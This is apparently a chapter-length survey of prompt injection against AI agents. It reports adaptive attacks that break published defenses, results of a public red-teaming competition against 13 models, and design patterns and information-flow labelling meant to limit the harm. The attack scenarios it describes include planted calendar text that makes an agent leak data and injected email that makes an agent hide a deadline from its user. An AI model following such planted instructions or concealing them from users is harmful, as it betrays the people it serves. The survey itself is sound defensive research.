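Parsing with the extra check has by far the lowest attack success rate, but without an attack the agent completes between a fifth and a third fewer tasks than it would without the defense. The drop was larger on the other two models, at more than 40 percent. Yu and colleagues found that qwen3-32b often misclassified normal data as a trigger and deleted something essential.

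They also acknowledge that the method misses data-flow attacks. A false email address for someone the user wants to pay has the right format and triggers no unexpected tool call, so it passes both steps. The parser is another weakness, because it is a language model that has to read the attacker's text. The tests used only three stock attacks, none of them written to target the parser.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

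That last limitation applies to most published defences. A fixed test uses the same list of attacks against every system, so it is easy to run and repeat. But real attackers can find out which defence they face and change their text until it works. This is called an adaptive attack, and security researchers normally judge a defence by the strongest one they can devise.

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used this method to test twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and the rest against prompt injections. The defences covered four approaches: changes to the prompt, training against known attacks, detectors, and tests with a secret like Data Sentinel's. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers ample computing power and also held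 an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defenses in over 90 percent of cases. Against spotlighting and sandwiching, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95 percent of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2 to 96 percent, and StruQ failed in every case. Three of the four detectors, including Protect AI's, failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71 percent of the time. MELON failed in 76 percent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about it and in 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked. The researchers also compared human attackers with an automated attack on a subset of the scenarios. The people collectively succeeded in all of them, and the automated attack succeeded in 69 percent.

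These percentages measure how often a determined attacker, with many tries and feedback on each, eventually found an attack that worked, not the chance that a single malicious email will work. When attacking detectors, for example, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because each defence wasn't tested on the same tasks. The results do undermine the original claims of near-zero attack success rates, which mostly reflected weak test attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

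### A public competition against 13 models

Most of those defences were academic add-ons to older models. The best evidence on how well commercial models resist skilled attackers comes from a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. 8,648 of those attempts, or 3.2 percent, succeeded.

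Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The agent used ordinary tools in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. Each scenario specified a user's request, a place where the attacker could write, and a harmful action related to the request. In one, the user asks which emails are urgent, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker tries to make the agent mark another email as read and leave it out of its summary, even though that email is about an important contract deadline.

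The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Dziemian and colleagues included this condition because people tend to look only at an agent's final message rather than search a long log of tool calls. Ordinary software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the injection, and the attack passed only with scores above 7. Seven scenarios used only the software check, and two used only the language model's scores.

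Attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had rates of 1.0 and 1.3 percent. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and against Opus in 13. Across all models, the rate was 4.8 percent in tool scenarios, 3.1 percent in computer-use scenarios and 2.5 percent in coding scenarios.

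The requirement to stay hidden lowers these figures. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its final message also met this requirement only 24 percent of the time. Dividing its 0.5 percent success rate by 0.24 suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts. For Gemini, the figure was about 16 percent. A user who learns from the final message that the agent has paid a stranger is better off than one who doesn't, but has still lost the money.

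A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it resists injections, and the developer's training methods seem to matter more. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions and found only a weak correlation, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on the science test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

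The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44 to 81 percent on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can therefore develop attacks against the most resistant model available and expect them to work on many others.

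How far the figures apply to real agents is harder to judge. The attackers knew far more than most real ones would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew the exact tool call they needed to cause and could see which tools the agent had used. The person sending an invitation to the schedule assistant knows none of this for certain. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off any filters they normally run alongside the model, and all but three models ran without extended reasoning, which may have weakened them. (Kimi K2 resisted slightly better with it than without it.)

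For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, because practice attempts that participants never submitted for judging count as failures, which lowers the rate, and a criminal with more at stake than a share of $40,000 might work harder. Participants also had only one turn with the agent, so they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages, because participants didn't know which model they were attacking and most models faced a similar number of people.

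### What a small success rate means over many tries

Half a percent sounds safe, but an attacker can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 0.5 percent, a single try fails with probability 0.995, and 100 tries all fail with probability 0.995^100, or about 0.61. The attacker therefore has about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. That chance passes 50 percent at 139 tries, and success is almost certain after 1,000. Invitations cost nothing to send, and one attacker can send them to thousands of people.

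Real tries are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, with stronger attacks, a single try against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent for ten tries and 63 percent for 100, while the formula would predict 38 percent and over 99 percent.

The main reason is probably that some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose an agent is immune in nine out of ten situations and has a 5 percent chance of failing per attempt in the tenth. The average is still 0.5 percent, but 100 attempts in one randomly chosen situation have only about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once, because in most situations further attempts are useless. Variation of this kind always makes the formula overestimate the risk. The competition results also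 suggest such variation. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. At a uniform 0.5 percent, participants should have broken it in around 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke it in 13. This comparison is rough because participants could choose which scenarios to attack.

Learning, by contrast, raises an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, and one who has found a working attack can reuse it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. For someone with such an attack, the chance of success is therefore closer to 50 percent than to 0.5 percent until the developer discovers the attack and trains against it. The 39 percent figure is best taken as an illustration of how quickly small risks add up, not as an estimate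 for any particular agent.

### Current models

All 13 models in the competition are now at least a generation old. Newer results come mainly from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 percent, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. Astra scored 99.99 percent on direct attempts to override the system's or developer's instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, matched that score on direct attacks but scored only 97.13 percent on indirect ones, which means that about one indirect attack in 35 gets through.

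OpenAI produced these figures with its own attacks. It used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so part of the improvement may be resistance to that attacker. A different attacker, especially a human, might succeed more often.

Anthropic's latest available figures, from July 2026, are for Claude Opus 5 and come partly from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded much more often against other companies' models, at 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Gray Swan gave AI companies the competition attacks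 on their own models, and the companies may have trained later models on them. If so, a benchmark with similar attacks would overstate how well those later models handle new ones.

The results also vary greatly with what the agent is doing and which safeguards are on. VentureBeat compares two tests of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th the rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Another VentureBeat article reports that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a web browser in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Most of that protection came from the software Anthropic runs around the model, so a developer who connects the model to a browser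 without that software shouldn't expect the lower figure.

Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder covered this result under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but also recalled OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet on the web, zero failures out of 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent, since 0.977^129 is about 0.05. The scenarios are also Anthropic's own.

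Gray Swan has since begun publishing results that it funds itself. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched late in 2026, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the most resistant to prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Anthropic's models are close behind. Attackers succeed far more often against the weakest models, at 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most of the weakest results come from open-weight models, which companies often choose so that they can run an agent on their own servers. No outside provider then filters what the agent reads, so the company has to supply the safeguards itself.

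## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted content

Training and filtering try to keep a model from following planted text. Another approach assumes the model will sometimes follow it and designs the surrounding software to limit the harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues build on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action, meaning a tool call with effects that matter outside the conversation, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The agent's answers must also be safe, since EchoLeak sent data out using only an image in an answer.

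Willison, commenting on the paper, assumes that anyone who gets text into a model's context controls everything the model then produces, including its tool calls. A designer who makes the same assumption doesn't need to know whether attacks succeed 0.2 or 20 percent of the time, but has to build a less general agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current class of models, so each of their six design patterns gives up some tasks to secure others.

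The bluntest way to apply the principle is a "fence", which *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses. The software removes every tool that an injection could misuse, at or before the agent's first contact with untrusted content. The fence also has to cover tools that could undo it, because withdrawing permission to run a command achieves nothing if the agent can still edit the settings that grant it. Like the stricter version of least privilege, a fence would block the email to John Doe along with the attack. Most of the six patterns let the agent act after reading untrusted text, as long as the text cannot influence which actions the agent takes.

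### Action-selector

In the action-selector pattern, the model turns the user's request into one or more actions from a fixed list. Ordinary software carries out the actions and shows the results to the user, but the model never receives them. For example, a shop's chatbot might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the page for changing a password.

The schedule assistant could work this way if its developer wrote a function that copies a day's calendar entries into an email to a chosen contact. The model would choose only the function, the date and the contact. The attacker's sentence would reach John Doe as a line of text in the schedule, without any model reading it on the way.

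An attacker can still manipulate the request itself, for example by tricking a customer into pasting a malicious prompt, but can only trigger an action from the menu. The drawback is that such an agent can do little, because the developer has to foresee every request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that limiting a file-organizing assistant to hard-coded commands removes most of what makes a language model useful, such as recognizing which documents relate to tax.

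### Plan-then-execute

A more flexible agent can write its own list of actions, provided it does so before it reads anything untrusted. The component that decides which tool calls to make is the planner, and the component that carries them out is the executor. Tool results can supply content for later calls, but they can't change the list. With the attacker's entry in the calendar, the schedule request runs like this:

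1. The planner receives the request and the tool descriptions. It hasn't seen the calendar.
2. It writes a plan with two calls. The first reads today's calendar, and the second sends an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body left blank.
3. The executor reads the calendar. The result includes the sentence asking for password-reset emails to go to an outside address.
4. A model turns the entries into a message to fill the blank. It may follow the attacker's sentence, but all it can produce is text for the body.
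5. The executor sends the email to John Doe and stops, because the plan contains no more calls.

The attack needed a search of the mailbox and an email to a stranger. The plan contains neither, so neither can happen, however persuasive the sentence is. But the attacker can still influence the body of the email. The schedule that John Doe receives could lack a meeting, contain an invented one, or include a link to a fake login page. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide to building such systems, gives a similar example. An agent follows its plan to summarize a report from the web and email the summary to a chief executive, and the summary contains a phishing message that the attacker put in the report.

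The protection also depends on how specific the plan is. If the plan specifies only the commands for finding and moving files, an injection could still make the agent find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Some requests don't allow a precise plan. When a user asks the assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a vacation, the assistant has to identify the recipients from the user's emails and meetings, and a stranger who sends enough invitations might be included. When the user asks for a reply to an email from the attacker, the attacker is the correct recipient, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hidden instruction could lead the assistant to gather sensitive information and encode it in the reply in characters the user can't see.

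The executor can also be a weak point. Some executors are ordinary software, but others are agents that run their own loop to complete each step. An injection into such an agent could control its tool calls within a step, even though the overall plan stays the same. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs. If the plan is to add up some costs and then email the total, the executor should not have access to the email tool during the addition.

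### Control flow and data flow

A fixed plan protects the agent's control flow (which actions run and in what order) but not its data flow, so an attacker can still change the values those actions contain. This protection is called "control-flow integrity", a term from computer security that originally meant an attacker can't make a program depart from its intended sequence of steps.

Fixing the plan prevents most of the danger in some tasks but very little in others. It doesn't help against a changed account number on an invoice, for example, because the payment is already in the plan. The forged emails and comments that Choi and colleagues planted would also work against a fixed plan if they only supplied false values.

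*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) turns this into a formal test. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. An injection succeeds if the real agent makes a call that the plan doesn't contain, or if the attacker corrupts a value that the plan uses. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* applies the comparison to one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker too. The plan contains one payment, so the imaginary agent pays at most once. The real agent pays the attacker and then the bill, so counting the payments is enough to reveal the attack. Counting would not reveal an attack that only changed the account number, because the agent would still make one payment.

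### Map-reduce

When an agent reads many documents together, one malicious document can affect how the agent treats the others. The map-reduce pattern has a separate model read each document.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of a user who wants the agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. In the "map" step, the software starts a model without tools for each file, and the model answers only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. In the "reduce" step, either ordinary code or a model with tools gathers the files that got a yes and sends them. If a model does this, the software must first check that every answer has a harmless form, such as a yes or a number.

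A malicious file can still cause the agent to class it as an invoice, but this gains the attacker little, since a fake invoice would have had the same effect. The file can't make the agent send other files. Similarly, a job candidate could inflate the score of their own résumé but couldn't make the agent reject everyone who had worked at a particular company. If the schedule assistant read each calendar entry separately, the attacker's entry could misstate its own time but couldn't make the assistant omit the dentist appointment.

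### Dual LLM

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat map-reduce as a special case of a design that Willison proposed two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The design divides the work between two models. The planner takes instructions from the user and has access to tools, but it never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model, which Willison expects to have "the potential to go rogue at any moment", reads the untrusted content and has no tools. The executor sits between them and, in this design, is always ordinary software.

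The planner has to make use of text that it must not read. Willison's solution is to pass the text by name. The executor stores each piece of untrusted text in a variable and tells the planner only what the variable is called. The schedule request then runs as follows:

1. The planner asks the executor to read today's calendar and store the result as $VAR1.
2. The executor does this and reports that it has finished. The attacker's sentence is now in $VAR1, where the planner can't see it.
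3. The planner asks for the quarantined model to write a schedule based on $VAR1.
4. The executor inserts the actual calendar entries into the quarantined model's prompt. The quarantined model may obey the attacker's sentence, but it can only write text. The executor stores that text as $VAR2.
5. The planner requests an email to john.doe@company.com with $VAR2 as the body.
6. The executor replaces the name $VAR2 with the stored text and sends the email.

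At the end, the planner's context contains the user's request, two variable names and some reports that steps have finished. Because nothing in it comes from the attacker, the planner can decide on one step at a time, much as in the ordinary agent loop, instead of writing the whole plan in advance.

As before, the attacker can rewrite the body but can't add a tool call or change the recipient. The quarantined model can leak less, however, because it received only today's entries. It could still leak those, and it could also write instructions aimed at John Doe's own AI assistant.

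Passing values by name stops the planner from reading a malicious value, but the planner can still use one. Suppose the user had asked for the schedule to go to whoever is organizing the afternoon meeting. The quarantined model would look for the address in the calendar, and the executor would store it as $VAR3. The planner would then send the email to $VAR3, even if it contained the attacker's address, unless another rule checked where the address came from.

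Willison would let the planner see untrusted output only if software can verify that it is one of a fixed set of categories. It is unclear how far designers can safely extend this exception. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model reduce outside documentation to a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders if even 30 characters is too many, and gives the example of a 29-character function name that reads like an order to delete everything "for compliance".

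He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. The quarantined model's text may also appear on users' screens, where it could persuade them to copy scrambled private data and paste it into the attacker's website.

### Code-then-execute

The planner can also write its plan as a computer program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, known as CaMeL, as an example. For the schedule, the program needs three lines:

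```
entries = calendar.read(today)
message = quarantined_model("Write a schedule from these entries", entries)
email.send(message, to="john.doe@company.com")
```

The body of the email is as exposed as before, but a program can contain calculations, loops and conditions. For example, it can send a separate email to each of several collaborators. It can also compare two job applicants' years of experience by subtracting one from the other, after quarantined models have extracted both numbers from the résumés. Because the complete program exists before it runs, other software can examine how data will move through it.

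If a plan contains conditions, an attacker can influence which branch runs by changing the data those conditions check. Suppose the user asks the assistant to accept John Doe's invitation if the afternoon is free and to decline it otherwise. The program contains both calls, and the attacker can't add a third, but a fake calendar entry that fills the afternoon makes the program decline. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduces the name "branch steering" for such attacks. The paper is about agents that operate a computer through its screen. The problem is more serious for these agents because web pages change while the agent is using them, so a plan written in advance needs branches for whatever might appear.

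*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) classifies branch steering as a violation of data flow, because every action belongs to the approved plan and the attacker has only supplied a false value. That is consistent, but it makes control-flow integrity a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. The attacker can't add actions to the plan but may be able to choose which branch runs, and so could trigger a harmful action in any branch.

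### Context-minimization

Most of these patterns rely on the user's request being trustworthy. Context-minimization is for cases where the request itself may contain an injection, because the user is malicious or has pasted in someone else's text. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to obtain a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for the latest offers. The software then deletes the customer's words from the context, including the text about the discount, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone.

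The customer's words can still affect the query, and any text kept from the first step can carry an injection into the second. In a medical version, a model summarizes a patient's symptoms, a doctor responds, and the model explains the response to the patient. If the developer deletes the patient's message, the summary remains and may repeat the injected text. The developer can delete the summary too, but then the explanation can't refer to anything the patient said. The developer could instead restrict the summary to a form with no free text. These measures don't help much with the schedule, because the attacker's sentence comes from the calendar.

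### ACE: planning without seeing the tools

A planner that never reads emails or web pages still reads the descriptions of its tools, which strangers may have written. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the risk on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates apps from one another while they run. A user with two apps installed, MetroHail and QuickRide, wanted to know the fare for a trip. QuickRide's description contained an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan. The planner did so, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare.

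ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, avoids this by planning before it looks at the apps:

1. The planner receives the user's request and, if necessary, a trusted summary of the setting. It invents the apps it would like to have, specifying a name, a description and the types of input and output for each. It then writes a program that uses them, in a restricted form of Python. To email a file, it might invent a file reader and an email sender. This is the abstract plan.
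2. Software shortlists the installed apps whose descriptions resemble each invented one. A model then judges each pair separately and adapts the inputs and outputs where they don't fit. Since it considers one installed app at a time, QuickRide's description can't affect what happens to MetroHail. The result is the concrete plan.
3. Before anything runs, ACE checks the plan against rules about which information may go where. It would reject a plan that passes bank details to an email app without clearance for financial data. If no combination of apps passes, ACE stops.
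4. Each app runs in its own container, with only the data and permissions it needs. The software checks that every result has the expected type.

Li and colleagues repeated the fare request, but this time QuickRide returned instructions to report an inflated price for MetroHail. IsolateGPT showed the user the inflated price. ACE's type check required a number from QuickRide, which had returned a sentence, so ACE showed MetroHail's real fare and an error for QuickRide. The type check would have accepted a false number for QuickRide's own fare.

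On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection attempts, ACE never ran the app the attacker wanted, while 7 percent of the attacks succeeded against a small model trained with StruQ. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacker apps ran in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues don't count these as failures, because the apps suited the task. In one case, the user asked about the risks of an investment, and the attacker's app offered market analysis. They are right that no injection had worked, but the cases show that an attacker can get an app into the plan by giving it an honest-looking description. The security score counts only whether the attacker's app ran, so it doesn't measure false data from an app that belongs in the plan.

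ACE used the right app in 84 percent of the InjecAgent cases with GPT-4o, and in about 60 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B, for different reasons. With Claude, ACE found a suitable installed app only 67 percent of the time, which is a risk of inventing apps without knowing which ones exist. With Qwen, it found one 88 percent of the time, but almost a third of the resulting plans failed when they ran.

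The apps in both benchmarks return canned results, so Li and colleagues also tested ACE on tasks with checkable answers, from the software company LangChain. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

| Task | Correct results | Cost per request | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing a word with one tool | 95% | $0.01 | 12 seconds |
| Typing a word with 26 tools, one per letter | 80% | $0.27 | 21 seconds |
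| Answering questions from a database with 17 tools | 86% | $0.10 | 15 seconds |

ACE takes longer as the number of apps grows, because a model has to compare every invented app with every plausible installed one. It was still faster than the published figures for IsolateGPT, which took 39 seconds with one tool and 127 seconds with 13, though the comparison is rough because those figures predate GPT-4.1. ACE handles only single requests, without follow-up questions. Li and colleagues offer no proof that its checks catch every leak, because Python is too complicated to analyse formally. The models they tested are all well out of date. Newer ones might write better plans, but the protection against added actions shouldn't depend on the model.

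### What a fixed plan costs

The biggest drawback is the loss of flexibility. An ordinary agent that answers questions from a database can read the result of its first query and write another if something is missing. If the model can't see the results, it can't do this. Some requests, such as "do what John asks in his email", can't be planned in advance at all. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences of all kinds, concludes that most of them can't support tasks in which the agent has to respond to what it reads.

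On the web, the planner often lacks the information it needs to write a plan. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that web agents should write a complete program before they see any page content. This requires a trusted list of each site's functions, with their inputs and outputs. Many sites have no such list, or one that covers only part of what a visitor can do. Baya, the agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), gets a searchable catalogue of functions and guidance for each site, but it is still only for tasks whose steps it can work out beforehand.

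Plans also fail partway through, for example because a site is down or a contact has no email address. An ordinary agent reads the error and tries something else, but a fixed plan stops, and the effort that went into it may be lost. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend letting the planner write a new plan after a failure, or including fallbacks in the original, such as a second tool to try if the first fails.

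Both remedies can weaken the protection. If the planner reads the failed tool's error message, it may be reading text the attacker wrote, and the new plan is then no safer than an ordinary agent's next step. The software could report only which step failed, but the planner would then have less information for the new plan. Fallbacks keep the planner away from untrusted text, but they add branches to the plan, so an attacker who can make a step fail can make the agent take the fallback.

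Fixing the plan first can increase or decrease the number of model calls. In the survey, 33 of the 41 defences needed extra computation, and a dual LLM system needs at least one more call whenever it interprets untrusted text. Plan-then-execute can save money on long tasks, because an expensive model writes the plan once and cheaper models or ordinary code carry it out. However, the user has to wait for the whole plan before anything happens, and for a request that needs only one or two tool calls, planning may cost more than the task itself.

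### A quarantined model with newer agents

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tests part of the dual LLM design on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Before the agent sees a web page, software replaces everything the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments, with placeholders. The agent has no fixed plan and works in its usual loop with what remains. When it needs to know something about a hidden passage, it asks a quarantined model. It specifies whether the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list, so an instruction to visit the attacker's website wouldn't fit.

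Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, with ten tasks each. The agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, even when the task depended on hidden text. With masking, the typical cost was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15 percent of the tasks became cheaper, apparently because the placeholders removed clutter. In a separate test, none of the attacks succeeded, although the researchers had strengthened them.

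The agents did slightly worse on a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers collaborate. They couldn't answer questions that required free text from a hidden passage, such as what new feature a user was requesting. They completed these tasks when Nikolić and colleagues let the quarantined model return text that the user had approved.

The guarantee holds only if the site's owner is honest and the software masks every untrusted part of the page. Labelling a site by hand took 15 to 30 rules, which seems manageable, but most owners haven't done it. Nikolić and colleagues therefore had a model work out the labels from a page's structure, with all the text removed. Of the kinds of element it should have masked, it missed none on Reddit, roughly 7 percent on Booking.com and roughly 10 percent on GitLab. An attacker who can write in a missed element can get unmasked text to the agent.

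False values also get through. Suppose the agent is looking for one problem report among several and asks the quarantined model about each in turn. An attacker can write a report that makes the quarantined model answer yes, and the agent then acts on the wrong report. Nikolić and colleagues found attacks of this kind on GitLab, assuming that the attacker fully controls the quarantined model's answers. They suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

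## Tracking where data came from and blocking unsafe actions by rule

A fixed plan doesn't stop an attacker from supplying a value, such as a recipient's address taken from the calendar. To catch this, the software has to track where each value came from.

In information-flow control, software labels every piece of data to record whether it is trusted and who may see it. When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy, a rule about which calls may run. The check is ordinary code that reads only the labels, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. The technique dates from the 1970s. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to agents in May 2025 in a system called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System).

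### Integrity and confidentiality labels

An integrity label records whether someone untrustworthy could have influenced the data. In the simplest version it has two values, trusted and untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may see the data. It can also have just two values, public and secret, but in an office a list of permitted readers is more useful.

Labels have an order, from less to more restrictive. Untrusted is more restrictive than trusted, because the software allows fewer actions based on untrusted data. A short list of readers is more restrictive than a longer one that includes the same people. When two pieces of data are combined, the result gets the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. This operation is called the join, written ⊔. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and only people on both lists may read it:

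(trusted, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (untrusted, {B, C, D}) = (untrusted, {B, C})

Reader A may not see the second item, so A may not see a text that draws on it either.

Reader lists can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. A reply that draws on both emails has the reader list {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would be on both lists and the agent could send the reply.

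### How one untrusted item taints the context

Software can often trace which inputs affected a result in an ordinary program, but in a language model any word in the context might affect any word of the output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls precise tracking through a model an open challenge and concludes that, for now, developers have to assume the output carries the labels of every input.

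For an agent in the basic loop, the context's label is therefore the join of the labels of all the messages in it. At the start, the context is trusted and public. Once the calendar result containing the attacker's entry arrives, the whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call the model generates afterwards. Security researchers call this tainting. Reading trusted documents later doesn't undo it, because a join can only keep a label as it is or make it more restrictive.

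If a policy allows consequential actions only from a trusted context, it now blocks the email to John Doe, although the user asked for it. When Costa and colleagues enforced such policies on a basic agent with GPT-4o and no attacker present, the share of office tasks it completed fell from 75 to 37 percent, and the share of Slack tasks from 93 to 20 percent. Confidentiality labels can also block legitimate actions. On a long task, the context can accumulate so many restrictions that the agent can't send anything to anyone. Security researchers call this accumulation label explosion.

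Some researchers try to make the labels more precise. Siddiqui and colleagues look for the subset of messages that influenced an answer, generate the answer again from that subset, and give the new answer only the subset's labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. The protection would then presumably depend on how good the estimates are. The paper also suggests less restrictive labels for text with a verified origin, such as documentation its publisher has signed. FIDES still uses the simple join, but keeps restrictive data out of the context instead.

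### How FIDES handles a tool call

FIDES borrows Willison's separation of a planner from a quarantined model. However, it hides only data that would change the context's label, whereas Willison would hide everything from outside. For each tool call it works as follows:

1. The tool returns its result, and software attaches labels to it, either one for the whole result or one for each field. In an email, the sender's address can count as trusted if the mail server has authenticated it, while the subject and body are untrusted.
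2. The software compares each field's label with the context's. If adding the field would make the context more restricted, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the other fields as normal.
3. If the planner needs something from a hidden field, it asks the quarantined model a question and specifies the type of answer, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. Constrained decoding, which stops a model from generating anything outside a given format, can enforce the type. The software stores the answer in a new variable, labelled with its type and with the join of the labels of everything that went into the question.
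4. The planner can also open a variable, and the context then takes on that variable's label. A policy can make an exception for a yes or no, since an attacker can influence only one bit of it, but not for free text.
5. The planner proposes its next call. The software replaces any variable names with their contents, which keep their own labels, and tests the call against the policy for that tool.
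6. If the call passes, the software runs it. If not, the software blocks it and tells the planner, which can try another approach.

One of AgentDojo's travel tasks shows why the types matter. The user asks the agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and book a room if the rating is above 4. FIDES hides the reviews from the planner, and the quarantined model determines whether the rating is high enough. The planner opens the answer, which is the single word "true", and makes the reservation. No text from the reviews reaches the planner, but a false review could still change the answer.

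Labelling each field should also help against the forged emails that Choi and colleagues described, because a second email forged inside the body stays in the same untrusted variable as the rest of the body. But the quarantined model could still mistake the forgery for a real email.

### The schedule request with labels

Suppose that John Doe is allowed to see the user's work calendar, and that the developer has set two policies for sending email. The integrity policy requires the planner to have chosen both the call and the recipient in a trusted context, though the body may be untrusted. The confidentiality policy requires every recipient to be on the body's list of permitted readers. The request then produces these labels:

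| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| The call to read the calendar | Trusted | Everyone |
| Today's entries, stored as $VAR1 | Untrusted | User, John Doe |
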